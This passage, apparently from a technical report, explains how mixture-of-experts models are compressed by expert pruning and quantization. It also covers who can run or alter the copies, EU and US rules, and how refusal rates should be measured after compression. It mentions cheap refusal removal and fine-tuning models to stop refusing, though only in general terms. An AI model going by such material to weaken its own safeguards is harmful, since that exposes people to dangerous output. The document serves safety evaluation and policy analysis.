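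Low-rank factorisation avoids the problem of scattered zeros by replacing a weight matrix with the product of two thinner ones. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. Replacing it with a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix and a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix halves that to about 8.4 million, and ordinary hardware can multiply both without a special format. The shared dimension, here 1,024, is called the rank. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the two thin matrices whose product is closest to the original by keeping the 1,024 strongest patterns and dropping the rest. It needs no training, but works well only if the dropped patterns contribute little. Researchers have applied it to the experts in mixture-of-experts models, sometimes after deleting some experts. One such pipeline, MoE-I², ends with fine-tuning to recover lost performance, so it isn't training-free as a whole.

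### Deleting whole experts

Removing an expert saves its full share of memory, because its whole block of weights disappears from the file, along with its entry in the router. The smaller model needs no special format. Removal doesn't reduce the computation per token, because the router still picks the same number of experts from the smaller pool.

In the notation of Lasby and colleagues, the output of a mixture-of-experts layer for a token x is

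h(x) = Σ g_k(x) · f_k(x), summed over the experts k that the router selects for x,

where f_k(x) is the output of expert k and g_k(x) its router weight. The weights of the selected experts add up to 1. If someone deletes expert j, tokens that never used it are unaffected in that layer. For tokens that did use it, the router brings in the next-best expert and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

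A simple rule is to delete the experts that the router picks least often. But an expert might be rare because it specialises. Suppose expert A handles 1,000 tokens of the sample text with a router weight of 0.1 and an output norm of 2, while expert B handles only 10 tokens, with a router weight of 0.5 and a norm of 3. A frequency rule deletes B. REAP, the method of Lasby and colleagues, averages over the tokens that actually reach the expert:

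S_j = (1 / |X_j|) · Σ g_j(x) · ‖f_j(x)‖₂, summed over the tokens x in X_j,

where X_j is the set of tokens routed to expert j. A scores 0.2 and B scores 1.5, so REAP deletes A. The reasoning is that the router weight of the replacement expert can't be larger than that of the deleted one. The error from the swap is then at most g_j times the sum of the two experts' output norms. The replacement varies from token to token, so REAP scores only the part that belongs to the deleted expert.

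### Why not merge experts instead?

Merging sounds gentler than deleting, since it combines two similar experts into one and keeps something of both. Lasby and colleagues argue that it causes an error no choice of merged expert can remove. Take two experts i and j, and let r(x) = g_i(x) / (g_i(x) + g_j(x)) be the share of their joint weight that the router gives to i. Their joint contribution to the output is

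(g_i + g_j) · (r · f_i + (1 − r) · f_j).

The share r changes from token to token. After merging, the router has only the summed weight g_i + g_j left to set, and the merged expert has to use one fixed share α for every token. The average squared error is then

E[(g_i + g_j)² · (r − α)² · ‖f_i − f_j‖²].

If the router mixes two experts 90/10 for one token and 10/90 for another, the best fixed mix is 50/50, which is off by 0.4 for both tokens. A fixed mix avoids output error only if the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts give identical outputs.

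The derivation simplifies real merging by averaging the experts' outputs. Actual methods average their weights, which gives a different result because experts aren't linear. The derivation also doesn't prove that deleting is better, since deletion introduces its own errors. Lasby and colleagues say that neither method is clearly superior in every case, and their results depend on the test. After halving the number of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found that the merging method HC-SMoE scored 54.2% on multiple-choice questions, compared with 50.3% for REAP. On coding, which requires long answers, REAP scored 54.1% and HC-SMoE 36.4%, compared with 55.8% for the unpruned model.

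### How much ability expert pruning costs

Lasby and colleagues tested REAP on models from about 21 billion to about a trillion weights. Four of them show the range.

| Model | Coding, unpruned | 25% removed | 50% removed | Multiple choice, unpruned | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.8 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 72.1 | 66.5 | 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (107 billion) | 58.0 | 58.5 | 51.5 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 55.4 |
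| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K2 (1 trillion) | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

Removing half the experts largely preserves coding performance in three of the four models but lowers multiple-choice accuracy in all four. Kimi K2, which already had 4-bit weights before pruning, also got much worse at using tools over several turns. Removing a quarter of the experts cut its score from 35.5 to 26.3, and removing half cut it to 16.4. The claim of near-lossless compression therefore holds for coding, where the calibration data included code.

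Removing experts hurts some models much more than others. vLLM's *Mixture of Experts (MoE) Compression with REAP Expert Pruning*, a documentation page for a program that runs language models, gives results for two models on school maths problems. Qwen3-30B scored 96.7% with all its experts and 96.5% with half of them. Moonlight-16B, a smaller model from Moonshot AI, scored 83.3% with all its experts, 66.4% with a quarter removed and 14.1% with half removed. The page's explanation is that Moonlight's experts overlap less, which is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and router design.

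Removing experts generally harms a model much more than rounding its weights. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Benazir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with REAP, llama.cpp's weight formats and KV-cache quantization, separately and stacked. In Qwen3-30B, removing about a fifth of the experts raised perplexity by 28.5%, while rounding all the weights to Q4_K_M raised it by only 0.7% and saved far more memory. The pruned model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, fell from 93.9% to 81.1%, but its school maths score didn't fall. Rounding the pruned model's weights as well, and then its KV cache to 8 bits, changed little, so the quality of a stacked build depends mostly on the pruning, at least at these settings.

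### RAZOR: counting what the other experts can replace

REAP measures the size of an expert's contribution but not its direction. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) showed with a small example that this can lead to removing the wrong expert. Three experts have equal router weights, and each outputs a single number. The outputs are 8, 3 and 10 in one case and 8, 3 and −10 in the other. The sizes are the same, so any rule based only on sizes and router weights must delete the same expert in both cases.

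| Outputs | Average | Change if 8 goes | Change if 3 goes | Change if ±10 goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8, 3, −10 | 0.33 | 3.83 | 1.33 | 5.17 |

If a layer averages the outputs of three experts, and those outputs are 8, 3 and 10, REAP's rule would delete the 3 because it is smallest in magnitude. That is the worst choice, since it moves the average from 7 to 9. Deleting the 8 is safest because it is close to the average, which only falls to 6.5 without it. If the outputs were 8, 3 and −10, deleting the 3 would change the average least, so REAP's rule would be right.

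Song and Zheng's score measures how far each expert's output lies from the layer's combined output. They write the combined output as c and the residual of expert i as r_i = f_i − c. If nothing replaces the deleted expert, the layer's output changes by exactly

w_i / (1 − w_i) · ‖f_i − c‖₂

where w_i is the router weight. For the 8 in the first case this is (1/3) / (2/3) × 1 = 0.5, as in the table. In practice the router does bring in a replacement, expert r with weight w_r, and the exact change becomes

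‖w_i r_i − w_r r_r‖₂ / (1 − w_i + w_r).

The replacement can change which expert is safest to delete. Suppose three experts output 8, 3 and 10, the next in line also outputs 3, and all four have equal weight. Deleting the expert that outputs 3 then changes nothing, while deleting the one that outputs 8 changes the average from 7 to 5.33. RAZOR computes the change in output from deleting an expert for every sample token that reaches it, then takes the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large changes. It needs only forward runs of the model, with no gradients.

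The formula is exact when one expert is deleted and the layer's inputs stay fixed. Real pruning deletes up to half the experts at once, possibly including the replacement the formula assumes, and changes the inputs to later layers. Song and Zheng found that making the formula more exact by adding the factor 1/(1 − w_i) didn't always bring the pruned model's predictions closer to the original's. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The factor reduced KL on GLM-4.7-Flash but raised it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by 7.1% with a quarter of the experts removed and 11.8% with half removed.

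RAZOR beat REAP in every benchmark comparison Song and Zheng ran. The scores below are averages over nine tests, including competition maths, coding, tool use and graduate-level knowledge.

| Model | Unpruned | REAP, 25% removed | RAZOR, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed | RAZOR, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 44.8 | 42.4 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61.6 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 58.7 |
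| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 59.2 | not run | 61.0 | not run | 55.6 |
| Hy3 | 63.7 | not run | 63.4 | not run | 59.5 |

With 25% of the experts removed, average scores stay near the originals, and with 50% removed, all four models do worse. The losses are concentrated in knowledge. With half its experts removed, Hy3 fell from 64.7 to 46.3 on the graduate-level test, while its competition maths score rose from 82.9 to 92.3. Pruning also changes behaviour that the scores don't measure. With thinking mode off, 25.8% of the half-pruned Qwen3.6's coding answers hit the length limit, compared with 16.0% for the original.

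It is less clear why RAZOR wins. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, also calculated the exact damage from a single deletion and compared it with a score that takes less compute, the sum of router weight times output norm. Across four models, the experts selected for deletion under the two measures usually overlapped by around 95%, which suggests that direction rarely changes the choice. But Liu and colleagues summed the damage over tokens instead of taking a root mean square, and they tested different models. Song and Zheng report that switching from a plain mean to the root mean square changed, on average, 11 of the 128 experts kept per layer in Qwen3.6 at 50%. So RAZOR's advantage may come partly from how it averages. Song and Zheng's results also come from single pruned versions of each model and include no uncertainty estimates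 for individual tasks, so an independent replication would be useful.

### Calibration data decides which abilities survive

All of these scores depend on the sample text. If the text contains no Japanese, an expert that specialises in Japanese will have a low score or none, and the method will delete it. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on C4, a large collection of web text, instead of on programming examples, coding accuracy collapsed. Several of the compressed models scored 0% because they no longer produced coherent output.

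OpenMOSE's *GLM-5.3-Flash-REAP-250B-A18B* is a pruned build of Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 288 experts in each of 42 layers. OpenMOSE ran 2.1 million tokens of chat and code through the original model and found that the router used all 12,096 experts, most of them about equally often, so there were no idle experts to remove without affecting the model's output.

OpenMOSE then calibrated REAP twice, once on about 8.4 million tokens of multilingual chat and once on the same amount of code. The two rankings agreed on 88% of the experts to keep and differed on about 27 per layer, which was enough to remove some of the model's abilities. With 224 experts per layer chosen from chat alone, the model lost most of its coding ability. With 208 chosen from code alone, it could still write code but could no longer write Japanese.

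The code specialists ranked around 240th on chat text, just below the cutoff of 224. When the sample text included code, they rose to around 186th. Using eight times as much chat data changed only 8% of the selection, so more of the same text wouldn't have kept them in. OpenMOSE judged the lost abilities by trying out the models, without standard benchmarks, and the two versions kept different numbers of experts. Neither weakness easily explains the collapse of a whole language, though.

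On code, the layers of the chat-calibrated model had only about 26% more output error than those of a version whose calibration included code, yet the chat-calibrated model had lost most of its ability to program. OpenMOSE explains that errors compound as a model writes, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Benazir and colleagues ran a more controlled test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In every run they deleted 30% of the experts with REAP and rounded the result to Q4_K_M, varying only the calibration text. These are the percentages of problems each version solved.

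| Calibration text | HumanEval (coding) | MBPP (coding) | Hard maths | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture from the REAP paper | 71.3 | 14.8 | 53.9 | 88.3 |
| C4 web text | 28.1 | 52.4 | 29.7 | 89.8 |
| Code only | 66.5 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 89.1 |
| Maths only | 72.0 | 26.4 | 56.0 | 89.6 |

HumanEval scores ranged from 28.1% to 72.0% depending only on the calibration text, while school maths scores hardly changed. The pattern is less tidy than OpenMOSE's, because calibrating on maths preserved HumanEval performance better than calibrating on code did. The web text that badly lowered the HumanEval score also gave the best score on MBPP, another test of short programs. Each row used only one random seed, so luck may explain some of the differences, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points. The topic of the calibration text seems to be only a rough guide to which abilities a pruned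 model keeps, so anyone who cares about an ability has to test it directly.

Some scores depend less on the calibration text than others. Liu and colleagues wrote the common scores as one formula with optional terms for how often the router picks an expert, how heavily it weights the expert, and how large the expert's output is. They then measured how much the choice of experts changed between calibration sets. Most of the change came from the frequency term, and some came from the router weights. Their score, MAN, is the average output norm over the tokens that reach an expert, without the router weight.

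With C4 as the calibration text and a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts removed, the model pruned with MAN scored 86.8% on a coding test, compared with 87.1% for the unpruned model. REAP pruning gave 59.9%, and a plain frequency rule gave zero. With code as the calibration text, all three methods gave scores between 85% and 87%. On creative writing after C4 calibration, however, MAN came last of the seven pruning methods compared. A more robust method therefore reduces the dependence on calibration text, but developers still have to decide which abilities matter.

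OpenMOSE dealt with the problem by ranking the experts separately for chat and for code, giving each expert its better rank of the two, and keeping the top 228 in each layer. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original 86.0% of the time, and its perplexity on new text was 2.8% higher than the original's. An earlier version, which kept 224 experts chosen with a single mixed calibration set, had 5.8% higher perplexity, though it was also slightly smaller.

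Protecting more abilities leaves fewer experts to delete. Keeping every expert in the top 224 for either chat or code would have kept about 251 of the 288, and each further ability would presumably add more. OpenMOSE advises adding a calibration set for every ability the model must keep, but it had no separate set for refusing harmful requests. An expert that mattered mainly for refusal would therefore have survived only if it also ranked high on chat or code.

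## Who can run, compress and modify a model once it is smaller

OpenMOSE published its pruned copy of GLM-5.3-Flash for anyone to download, but most people who download it couldn't run it. Running a model, compressing it and changing how it behaves require different hardware and skills, and compression has spread some of these abilities much more widely than others.

### Running a model

GLM-5.3-Flash has about 321 billion weights. Z.ai publishes them in an 8-bit format, in files totalling 328 GB. OpenMOSE deleted about a fifth of the experts, which left 250.5 billion weights and 265 GB of files. Some graphics processors can't compute in that 8-bit format. On those, the software converts the weights to 16 bits, and even the pruned model then needs about 500 GB of memory.

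| Format | GLM-5.3-Flash | With a fifth of its experts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 643 GB | about 500 GB |
| 8 bits, as published | 328 GB | 265 GB |
| 4.89 bits (a typical Q4_K_M file) | 196 GB | 153 GB |
| 4 bits exactly | 161 GB | 125 GB |

The 643 GB figure and the last two rows are estimates from the number of weights and the bits per weight. Real 4-bit files would be larger than the bottom row because they also store scales. Even so, rounding clearly saves more memory here than pruning, since the whole model at 4 bits is much smaller than the pruned one at 8. Doing both would reduce 328 GB to between 125 and 153 GB.

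At 125 GB, the pruned model is still more than three times what a gaming graphics card with 32 GB can hold. A desktop computer with enough ordinary memory could hold it, but that memory is slower, so speed depends on how much of the model the computer has to read for each token. GLM-5.3-Flash and its pruned copy both use 18 billion weights per token, which take up 9 GB at 4 bits. A computer that reads 90 GB per second from memory could therefore write at most ten tokens per second with either model. At 8 bits, the limit would be five tokens per second. If the pruned model weren't a mixture-of-experts model, the computer would have to read all 125 GB for every token and would write less than one token per second.

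Compressing the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each one stores a 1,024-number key and a 1,024-number value for every token. That makes 65,536 numbers per token, or about 131 kB at 16 bits. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 13.1 GB of cache, while the model's weights take 4.9 GB as a Q4_K_M file. Rounding the cache itself to 8 bits would halve it. A model that fits easily on a small graphics card may still run out of memory partway through a long document.

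Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. The finding appears in its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, and a copy on the Longterm Wiki gives the details. A single RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI compared them on four measures, including a test of graduate-level science questions and a ranking based on people's preferences between answers.

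Epoch AI counted models of up to 40 billion weights as fitting on that card. The card has 32 GB of memory, and 40 billion weights take 80 GB at 16 bits each, so the largest of these models fit only at about 6 bits per weight or fewer. The trend therefore depends partly on quantization. If the benchmark scores came from full-precision versions, the lag for the copies people run would be somewhat longer. Epoch AI cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, which would also lengthen the real lag.

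The figures date from 2025, but later evidence on open-weight models (models whose weights the developer has published) is similar. In May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that, according to the International AI Safety Report, open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. That comparison covers open-weight models of every size, including ones far too big to run on a gaming graphics card.

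### Making a compressed copy

Rounding needs little hardware. A user can make a k-quant without ever running the model, and even GPTQ needs only one graphics processor.

Choosing which experts to delete takes more computing resources. OpenMOSE had to run the original GLM-5.3-Flash over its chat and code calibration sets, converting the weights to 16 bits during the run. Holding the whole model in memory at 16 bits would take the 643 GB listed in the table, far more than a home computer has.

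OpenMOSE needed to score the experts only once per calibration set. It saved the scores in a file of about 200 MB and could then write a pruned model of any size in a few minutes on an ordinary processor, without loading the model. The software copies the chosen experts' weights unchanged from the original files, renumbers them, removes the deleted experts from the router, and updates the expert count in the configuration file. The pruned model runs on the same code as the original.

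OpenMOSE also published a log of its combined scores for every expert, so that others can check or reuse the selection. Someone who cannot afford the calibration run can start from these scores, and someone with no interest in the method can just download the finished model. Any gaps in the calibration data will also affect the model they download.

Companies do the same on a larger scale. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Cerebras, the American chip company whose researchers developed REAP, published 30 pruned builds of models by Alibaba, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and StepFun on Hugging Face. The builds range from 23 billion to 508 billion weights. The two smallest, with 23 billion and 25 billion weights, were downloaded most, which suggests that many people want models they can run at home. But the counts were low, at 892 and 651, and the 508-billion-weight build of DeepSeek-V3.2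 came third with 582. Hugging Face counts downloads by month, so these figures are not totals.

### Changing how a model behaves

Fine-tuning used to need much more memory than running a model. For every weight, the computer had to hold the weight, its gradient, and two running averages that the usual optimiser keeps. If each took 16 bits, that was 8 bytes per weight, or 64 GB for a model of 8 billion weights, plus memory for the activations needed to compute the gradients.

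LoRA, a method from 2021, avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. Where a layer computed Wx, it now computes

Wx + BAx

where B and A are thin matrices like those in low-rank factorisation. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the shared dimension is 16, then A and B together have 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W. Only those need gradients and running averages.

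The frozen weights still had to be stored in memory, usually at 16 bits each. In 2023, Tim Dettmers, who had led the work on LLM.int8(), and three colleagues introduced QLoRA, which stores W at 4 bits and keeps A and B at higher precision. Training computes gradients through the rounded weights but updates only A and B. For a model of 8 billion weights, W then takes about 4 GB. Dettmers and his colleagues fine-tuned a model of 65 billion weights, which would have taken about 33 GB after rounding, on one graphics processor with 48 GB of memory.

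In QLoRA, the addition BA starts at zero, so training begins from a model with the full rounding error. LoftQ, also from 2023, chooses the rounded weights and the starting values of A and B together, so that the rounded weights plus BA are as close as possible to the original W. After QLoRA training, adding BA to the 4-bit W gives numbers that are no longer on the grid, and rounding them again can undo some of the training. QA-LoRA, from the same year, restricts the form of BA so that the sum can stay on the grid.

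Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, list QLoRA alongside LoRA as a standard way to adapt models on workstations, vehicles and phones. They worry that it puts everything the model learned in fine-tuning into a small file that people share separately from the model. Such a file is easier to steal or tamper with than a full model, and may reveal something about the data used for fine-tuning.

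QLoRA matters for safety mainly because it lets people fine-tune a model with only somewhat more memory than they need to run it at 4 bits. Someone who can run a compressed copy with a little memory to spare can probably also teach it a new style or a medical vocabulary, or train it to stop refusing. A model fine-tuned this way is no longer an example of training-free compression, so it is poor evidence about how quantization affects refusal.

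People can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model cheaply and without much expertise. According to an NPR report carried by WXXI News, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 such models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. That number covers only models altered by one popular method. NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that these models outnumber those altered in other ways.

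The count that grew tenfold measures uploads, not users, and it may include the same altered model several times because uploaders often publish one model at several bit-widths. Some of the growth may also reflect the growth of Hugging Face itself. Still, the count shows that altering a model in this way is no longer a specialist activity.

### What users gain and developers lose

Privacy is the best argument for running a model locally. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patient records to another company. Li and colleagues also list shorter delays, continued operation when a connection fails, and compliance with laws on where data may be stored. Many of these users can run a model locally only if it is compressed. Researchers benefit too, because they can examine a model's weights and activations only if they have a copy that fits on their hardware.

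Most people probably wouldn't save money by running a model on their own hardware, though someone who uses one heavily all day could. If a company charges $1 per million tokens, the $2,500 price of a top gaming card would buy 2.5 billion tokens. A card writing 50 tokens per second for one user would have to run nonstop for about 19 months to produce that many. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with a frontier model had been falling by a factor of five to ten per year. If prices fell fivefold over the next year, the same $2,500 would buy 12.5 billion tokens.

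A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add filters, suspend accounts and replace the model when it finds a fault, but it can do none of this for a copy on someone else's computer. It also can't learn how people use the copy, which is one reason the evidence of harm is limited. WXXI News reported growing but anecdotal evidence, including a user in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" model. Nobody can tell from anecdotes how common this is, or whether the model gave the user anything that a search engine wouldn't have.

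Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worried more about the encouragement altered models give than the information they provide. He said some cheerfully praised a plan to build a bomb, and he feared the effect on someone with few other social contacts. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told NPR that a model is a tool for finding and processing information, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, and argues that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would entrench their power.

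Weidmann's point about power has some merit. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, and Hunter both described legitimate uses for models that don't refuse, such as cybersecurity research and simulating terrorist attacks for the police. But the comparison with a search engine understates what a capable model could add, because a model can answer follow-up questions and adapt a plan to the user's circumstances, while a search engine returns existing pages. The comparison becomes less accurate as open-weight models improve.

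Most of this loss of control comes from publishing the weights, after which the developer can't recall them and people with enough hardware can run or alter them at full precision. Compression lets people with less hardware do so too. A 32 GB card holds at most about 16 billion weights at 16 bits each, or about 64 billion at 4 bits, less whatever space the cache needs. Someone limited to that card could already run a smaller model at full precision, so what they gain from compression is the difference in ability between that model and a compressed larger one. That gain is real but much smaller than the gain from having a model at all.

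Compression also creates many copies that differ from the one the developer tested, and the people who make them may not have tested them for safety. Some users remove refusals on purpose, while others who download a pruned build for its size may unknowingly get a model that refuses less. Fixes that depend on what a model learned before release hold up better in both cases. WXXI News reported early research in which leaving material on biological weapons out of the training data reduced how often a model gave harmful answers. Compressing such a model can't add the missing information.

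### The legal position of someone who compresses a model

European law puts most duties for a general-purpose AI model on its "provider", the person or organisation that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers must document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and, if the model poses "systemic risk", assess and reduce that risk. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, so on a literal reading anyone who uploads a compressed copy under their own name might look like a provider.

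The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat someone who modifies another developer's model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

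Training-free compression comes nowhere near either number. Running a model forwards takes roughly two operations per active weight per token. OpenMOSE's two calibration sets came to about 16.8 million tokens, and GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion weights per token, so the calibration took about

2 × (18 × 10⁹) × (16.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The lower of the two substitute thresholds is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, some 55,000 times what OpenMOSE's calibration used. OpenMOSE would have had to run more than 900 billion tokens through the model to reach it. This comparison counts every calibration operation as training, which is probably an overcount, because the clearest cases under the guidelines are computations that directly contribute to updating the weights. Methods that tune the rounding, like SignRound, use more computation per token but run for only a few hundred steps, so they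 should also fall far short.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and the threshold is meant to leave most fine-tuning and minor changes free of these duties. A modifier who crosses it has to document only the modification and its new training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are also exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Its power to fine providers began on 2 August 2026.

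A developer that compresses its own model has the same duties for the compressed version as for the original. In the guidelines, the Commission names quantization among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it treats everything the provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If Z.ai released its own 4-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash, its duties for the original would cover that version too, whereas an outsider who uploaded an identical file would ordinarily have no duties as a provider.

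The Commission expects a modification that reaches the threshold to change a model significantly, and says that few current modifications are likely to reach it. But computation is a poor guide to how much a modification changes safety behaviours, since people can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The underlying test mentions systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle look past the threshold in a particular case. A later document from the Commission's AI Office leaves some room for this. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, obligations under that document may shift with the level of modification and with who controls the resulting system. A company that builds a compressed model into a product may also have duties as the provider of that product, whether or not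 it counts as the model's provider.

California and New York regulate far fewer developers. California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, approved on 29 September 2025, applies to "frontier developers". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, these are developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and modifications. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million have heavier duties. Legislators narrowed the bill to exclude models below the computation threshold, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

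New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original version also covered any model made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation. The amendment dropped this clause and adopted California's definition of "frontier model" almost word for word (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

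The old clause would have treated some compressed models differently from others, a distinction that no longer matters in New York. A copy made only by rounding or deleting weights involves no distillation. But a build like 0xSero's, whose routers were trained to match the original model's predictions, might have counted as distilled if the original had been a frontier model.

In the amendment's text, as the New York State Senate publishes it, a "frontier developer" is a person who trained the model and who personally used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computation, 10²⁶ operations. This suggests that someone who modifies a frontier model does not inherit all the computation behind it. The rule for counting operations could suggest otherwise if read alone, because the total includes the original training run and any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding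 foundation model". Somebody who spent 6 × 10¹⁷ operations on calibration falls short of the threshold by a factor of more than 100 million. The same reading probably holds in California, because the two laws match closely, but no court seems to have tested it in either state.

A frontier developer that releases a smaller copy of its own model presumably stays covered, since the original training run still counts. California may change who is covered. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

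## What it means for a safety behaviour to survive, and whether quality scores can show it

People who upload compressed models usually have no legal duty to test them, so a claim that a model's refusals survived compression depends on whichever tests someone chose to run. Survival can mean several things in these tests, and a model can meet one meaning but not another.

### Four senses of survival

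- The same average: the compressed model declines the same share of harmful requests, so its refusal rate is unchanged.
- The same answers: it declines the same requests as the original, prompt by prompt.
- The same resistance: it still declines when someone tries to get around the refusal.
- The same balance: it declines harmful requests as often as before, without declining more harmless ones.

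Suppose a full-precision model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and its 4-bit copy also refuses 90.

| | Copy refuses | Copy answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Original answers | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compressed copy has the same refusal rate as the original, but it answers six prompts that the original declined and declines six that the original answered. If the first six ask for help with weapons and the other six ask for insults, the copy is more dangerous.

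*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) therefore reports the share of previously refused prompts that the compressed model answers. Here the share is 6 of 90, or 6.7%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%. This measure ignores the six flips towards refusal, so it can suggest a loss of safety even when the overall refusal rate hasn't changed.

Some safety labels flip even when compression barely changes the model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights on 562 harmful requests, with each reply already steered towards compliance. Running the same full-precision weights twice gave identical text. The 8-bit copies predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet the judged label changed on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of the prompts. The rate of harmful replies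 moved by only about one percentage point in each model, too little to distinguish from zero. Kaya's explanation is that many replies were close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a tiny disturbance could change an early token and send the rest of the reply either way.

Even the other prompts in a batch can change a model's answer. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, ran SmolLM2-1.7B on 520 harmful instructions in batches of eight, then reran them in a different order. With LLM.int8(), which rounds activations as well as weights, 35 labels changed, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. At full precision, one label changed. Requiring the same answer to every prompt is therefore too strict a standard, because an 8-bit model can fail it when compared with itself.

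Comparing average rates is more practical, but small tests miss many changes. The usual method for paired answers, McNemar's test, ignores the prompts on which the two models agree and checks whether the flips are more lopsided than chance would explain. If no prompt flips towards refusal, six flips towards compliance are enough for significance at the conventional 5% level. If six prompts flip towards refusal, as in the example, 17 must flip towards compliance, which would lower the refusal rate from 90% to 79%.

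That is the smallest *observed* drop that would count. A real drop would have to be about 15 points for the test to catch it four times out of five. Catching a 5-point drop as reliably would take around 550 prompts, if the background rate of flips stayed the same. Kaya had the same problem with a run on 150 prompts, which was too small to show whether a 4-point difference between two builds was real.

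Resistance to attack, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing harmless ones, need their own tests. On 400 jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original. But the copy's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak was also 5.7 percentage points higher, while its refusal rate on plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed. So the drop in compliance came at least partly from refusing a style of writing more often, rather than from recognising harm better. Kaya hadn't planned the comparison behind the 5.7-point figure and didn't correct it for multiple testing, so that figure is less certain than the drop in compliance.

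Results from one kind of attack also don't carry over to another. The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original, but when the reply was already steered towards compliance, the copy gave harmful replies 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

Averaging over models can hide as much as averaging over prompts. Abbas and colleagues found that eight models below 2 billion weights refused an average of 18.6% of harmless prompts at full precision and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

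### How scoring can create or hide a change

All these rates depend on something deciding whether each answer is a refusal. Abbas and colleagues write the measured refusal rate as

m = s · π + (1 − c) · (1 − π)

where π is the true refusal rate, s the share of refusals that the scorer recognises, and c the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose s and c are both 0.9 and the true rate falls from 90% to 80%. The measured rate falls from 82% to 74%, so the scorer makes the drop look smaller but gets its direction right.

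A scorer's errors are most misleading when compression changes them. Suppose the true refusal rate stays at 90%, but the compressed model phrases its refusals differently and the scorer recognises only 75% of them. The measured rate falls by 13.5 points, from 82% to 68.5%, even though the model refuses as often as before.

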